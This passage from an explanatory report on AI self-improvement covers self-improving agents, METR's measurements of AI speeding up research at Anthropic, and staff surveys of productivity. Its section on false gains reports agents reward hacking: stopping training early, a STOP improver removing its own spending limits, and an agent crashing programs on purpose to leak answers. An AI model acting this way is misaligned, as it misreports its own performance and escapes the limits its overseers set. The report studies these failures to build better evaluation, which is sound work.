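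Srikanth and colleagues tested the improver separately, in what they call an ignition test. They gave version 47 the outer agent's job and compared it with the human-built agent that had produced it. Each made three runs of 50 proposals from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-built agent. Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 proposals and the human-built agent after about 40, but three runs each are too few to establish a difference. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

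### Agents that pursue research goals set by people

Agents could also contribute to a loop without editing themselves, by improving how developers train the next model. The agent in Karpathy's autoresearch did this when it cut training time by 11%. But the agent stayed the same, so the experiment shows that it could do useful research, not that it became a better researcher.

Researchers have since built harder tests of the same kind. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), published in August, gives agents ten research projects and four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm in each. Agents sometimes succeeded, but not reliably, and their results depended heavily on how much reasoning their settings allowed. PostTrainBench, featured in *Oral Session II* (2026) at an ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement, tests whether agents can automate post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text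 predictor into a useful assistant.

Agents can already beat people on some well-defined problems. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents try to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on held-out data, and the agents outperformed them.

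A comparison like this depends on how much each side spends. To account for cost, METR proposed in July 2026 measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Suppose a person needs $2,500 for each 1% improvement, while an agent finds 1% for $500 and then nothing more. The agent's horizon is $2,500, because at that budget both achieve 1%, and beyond it the person achieves more.

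METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to calculate that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. That cost stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

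METR then had six models try to improve on the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
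|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's setup was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, because the agents mostly ran out of good ideas rather than money. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and the maintainer considered those changes less useful for other models.

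METR concludes that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress on NanoGPT. The experiment did not measure what people and agents achieve together, which could be much more. Both models now have stronger successors, so the horizons describe mid-2026, not a current limit.

As evidence of a self-improvement loop, the comparison between models matters more than the size of the gains. Given the same job and budget, newer models made real improvements where older ones made none. This is one part of a loop, but it doesn't show that the older models helped create the newer ones.

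### False gains and the need for an outside judge

Some of the agents' apparent gains on NanoGPT came from random variation between runs. Others came from reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. For example, some agents stopped training as soon as the prediction error reached the target, even though the same recipe might miss it on another run. Zelikman and colleagues saw a related problem in STOP. When they wrote the spending limits into the improver's instructions, later versions of the improver removed them.

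*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a more elaborate case. In one test, an agent had to build a program that solved a difficult task. It instead built one that failed on purpose, so that the error messages would reveal the correct answers, which it then submitted. Stronger models tend to cheat this way more often and more subtly.

A false gain does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in a single task, because the system builds its next version on it. Srikanth and colleagues warn that one wrongly accepted rewrite could derail the rest of a run, so they checked whether AIDE² had made its agents more prone to reward hacking. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a GPU. The researchers timed each kernel alone, then put it into a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel crashed there or lost more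 than half of its speedup.

The final version still produced a misleading speedup in 32% of cases, down from 55% for the starting version and compared with 39% for the human-built agent. The drop is encouraging because the private score didn't reward honesty about kernels. But there were only 38 cases, so the final version beat the human-built agent by just three.

A judge that the agents can't alter protects against some of this. In AIDE², the private score blocked many rewrites that scored well on the public one. Most proposals in a self-improvement loop are bad, so a system without a reliable judge would soon accumulate mistakes. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view that if an AI can't evaluate its own product, the process may stop after the first loop.

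Wen's survey of the field, posted in September 2026, also treats the quality of feedback and independent validation as central constraints. It finds that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but it does not find reliable acceleration.

The same judge also limits how far a system can improve. It rewards only what it measures, and once most versions score near the maximum, their scores no longer show which is best. More rounds also give the system more chances to find flaws in the judge. The strongest results so far come from work that a computer can check, such as code with tests. Much of AI research has no such check, including the choice of which problem to work on.

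According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls when the evaluator stays fixed. The researchers therefore let the evaluator evolve along with the agents. They describe the work as preliminary, and co-author Nic Lane calls it "a narrow result". Changing the evaluator makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score could mean better agents or a more lenient evaluator. To tell which, researchers would still need a fixed set of held-out tasks that neither the agents nor the evaluator had influenced.

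## Do records from AI companies show AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's records probably do show AI speeding up its research. METR concluded in November 2026, after eleven weeks of work at the company, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other records, such as code counts and staff surveys, are easier to see but measure research progress less directly.

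### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the scores came from both released and unreleased models, though METR's access to the unreleased ones was restricted.

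The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15.

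The confidence interval accounts for random variation but not for the choice of method. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's scores may be more reliable.

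METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. For tasks with clear specifications, METR estimates that Anthropic's current pace of improvement is roughly double the earlier pace, but it would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

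### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an obvious rival explanation, does not account for the speedup in the index. Steady growth in compute would have kept the index rising at its usual pace, so compute could explain the speedup only if its own growth had sped up. METR could check for this because Anthropic shared figures for training compute in each area of development, according to a passage from the assessment that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

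Training compute would have to grow much faster to double the pace of the index by itself. Suppose training compute used to grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 12-fold, and the index rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still grew threefold, training compute would have to grow 48-fold a year, which would be hard to miss in a company's records.

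With compute ruled out, the speedup could still come from better data, new training methods or larger research teams, as well as from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the speedup when it began in late 2025, so the 80% applies to autumn 2026 and not to the whole year over which METR measured the trend. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine the two estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and calculate that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

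A steeper trend alone is weak evidence that AI is responsible, since progress also sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI dates that earlier speedup to April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so its estimate compares the past year with a period when progress was already fast. METR needed other evidence to attribute the new speedup to AI, and Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted that evidence.

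### What outsiders can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

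Outsiders can't repeat the main measurement because they don't have access to the unreleased models. They also can't tell how METR divided the speedup between AI and other causes, or check its finding, reported by Lorica, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle these questions. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

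Readers have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters more than usual. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that being willing to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

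### A single jump or a faster trend

The steeper line could partly reflect one unusually good model. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, which became its largest family of models. A larger model can score higher without any lasting change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but thinks the newer internal models rule this out. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

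dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found a compromise that fits the data quite well. In this version, there is a jump at Mythos, and progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. Two of the internal models also share dates with public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, the graph contains fewer independent results than it appears to.

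The choice of benchmarks is another reason for doubt. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. Progress in programming matters more for a self-improvement loop, but developers can also train for it more directly. METR says that the link between its figures and broader real-world ability is uncertain. It also says that the best models are getting close to the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the latest results less informative.

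Forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Lifland and colleagues published a forecast less than three months before METR's report. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November.

Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, and thinks that those who were surprised had not taken the laboratories' own statements seriously. But a result that careful forecasters thought very unlikely is more likely than usual to contain an error. In a follow-up, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that some people are overreacting. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%.

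### Anthropic's estimates approach a factor of two

Anthropic's account changed quickly during 2026. In April, according to Kwa (2026), Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's abilities and risks) that the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In August, it published a risk report that described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

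For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had sped up 1.97 times. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

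A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation must be a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's public measurement can't show whether it has, because the confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

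The risk report also includes a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Claude Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic had kept Model 2 unreleased for its own use, so tests on public models can miss the systems most useful for building the next ones.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold researcher uplift

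If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimates how much more in three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. **Training compute grows no faster than before.** Better algorithms must then supply all the extra progress. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must triple in speed. If compute used to contribute only a third of the total, the same reasoning gives 2.5. Cotra arrives at 2.5 to 3 and widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
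2. **Research labour and experiment compute are equally important.** In a simple economic model, the speed of algorithmic progress is then proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). With no extra compute for experiments, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. This gives a researcher uplift of 4 to 9.
3. **Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.** The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the faster pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra thinks that the uplift may need to be about 10.

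Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate of 10, but calls that estimate very uncertain and says a substantially higher or lower figure is plausible.

The second step squares the result of the first, so a modest disagreement about progress leads to a large disagreement about researchers. The calculations in the table start from different figures in METR's assessment. They assume that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that compute previously accounted for half of all progress, and they leave out the third step.

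| Overall speed of progress, relative to the past | Speed if only AI's contribution counts | Required speed of algorithmic progress | Required researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 4.2 | 18 |

METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup near either end of this table, where the required uplift is about 2 or about 18. The required uplift also depends on the exponent used for labour. Greenblatt has suggested 0.55 instead of 0.5, which would lower Cotra's range from 4–9 to 3.5–7.4.

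The calculation also assumes that AI helps only by speeding up researchers' labour. But a strong model can produce training data for its successor or help a laboratory get more out of each experiment. If these effects account for part of the faster progress, researchers don't need to be working as fast as Cotra estimates.

### People are still in the loop

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. The researchers still choose the problems and judge the results. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

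If METR is right about the cause, this is the broadest kind of loop, in which AI systems help people build better AI systems. It doesn't require any agent to learn faster from its own experience. Anthropic's researchers could become ten times as productive using agents that start every job with no memory of the last one, as long as each new model started out more capable. The index measures each model's benchmark performance, so we can't use it to tell whether agents are getting faster at learning as they work.

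To test whether AI agents can speed up their own learning, Anthropic could give the same unfamiliar project to two agents, one with six months of notes on Anthropic's codebase and one with no notes, and compare how quickly they improve.

### Eight times as much code

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. This share is weak evidence that Claude speeds up the work, because it could reach 100% without saving any time if engineers spent as long checking Claude's code as they used to spend writing their own.

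The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Kwa, also of METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. The analysis is Kwa's own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher produces, such as plans and written results. If *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and everything else stays the same, then

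researcher uplift = 8^*β*

Kwa sets *β* at 0.5, which gives an uplift of √8, or 2.8. The result depends heavily on that choice, since a *β* of 0.3 gives 1.9 and a *β* of 0.7 gives 4.3.

It depends much less on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

| *σ* between code and other work | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
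|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

When *σ* is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers shift time away from coding. They can still produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, and the time this frees raises their output elsewhere. When *σ* is high, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speedup produces the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel out when code output rises eightfold, but they would not for every increase.

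Kwa then adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines, although the true ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 gives 4.4, which lowers the uplift to about 2.

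Some of the code may matter little. Kwa describes colleagues at METR producing visualisers and web interfaces that nobody would have built by hand. People may also write more code because they enjoy working with AI. But the calculation could also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also sped up the rest of the work by 1.3 times, the simplest estimate of the speedup would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents alone is about 2.5.

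In Cotra's model, with compute supplying half of past progress, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. The latter figure is well below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues derive from METR's figures for the autumn. The gap might be because AI became much more useful between spring and autumn, because it also helps outside coding, or because one of the estimates is wrong.

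A self-improvement loop requires newer models to help more than older ones did, so how code output changed over time is more relevant than how large it was. Compared with the years before 2025, output per person was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The largest rise came when Mythos Preview was available inside the company. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains that rise, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times as high. But engineers also learned to use agents better and had more computing power to run them, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

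OpenAI's account of its own research is harder to interpret. The 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to its coding agents measures how much its researchers use AI. That rise could have come with a large gain in research, a small gain, or a lot of waste.

### Why staff surveys mislead

The productivity uplift from AI reported in surveys at Anthropic has risen over time. In an earlier survey, heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. By March 2026 the median was 4, and recent informal reports put it at about 12. The groups and questions may have differed, so the rise is better evidence of growing enthusiasm than of growing productivity. The thread's writer suspected that even the earliest figures were inflated.

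METR (2026) criticised one of these surveys in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had cited the survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it, so asking only about full automation would miss much of the effect.

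METR had good reason to distrust self-reports. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%.

Developers who took 19% longer on a task were working at 0.84 times their normal speed, but they thought they were working at about 1.2 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff made the same proportional error, a reported uplift of 4 would really be 2.8. No one knows whether they do, since the developers in the trial were less used to working with AI and had much weaker tools. The 19% slowdown applies only to early 2025, but people can still be wrong about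 whether AI is helping them at all.

METR began repeating the trial with better models in August 2025. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those 10, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February, METR (2026) explained why it did not trust these results.

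Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, which saves 26% of the time overall. But if the developer leaves the two tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

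Developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited, and then could not say how long each task had taken. Some also chose different kinds of tasks because they had AI, or did the same task to a different standard. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers.

Self-reports therefore tend to overstate how much AI speeds up work, while trials that forbid AI now tend to understate it, and both errors may grow as the tools improve. METR is considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part.

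A company could avoid much of this problem by giving some teams its newest model and others the previous one, since nobody would have to work without AI.
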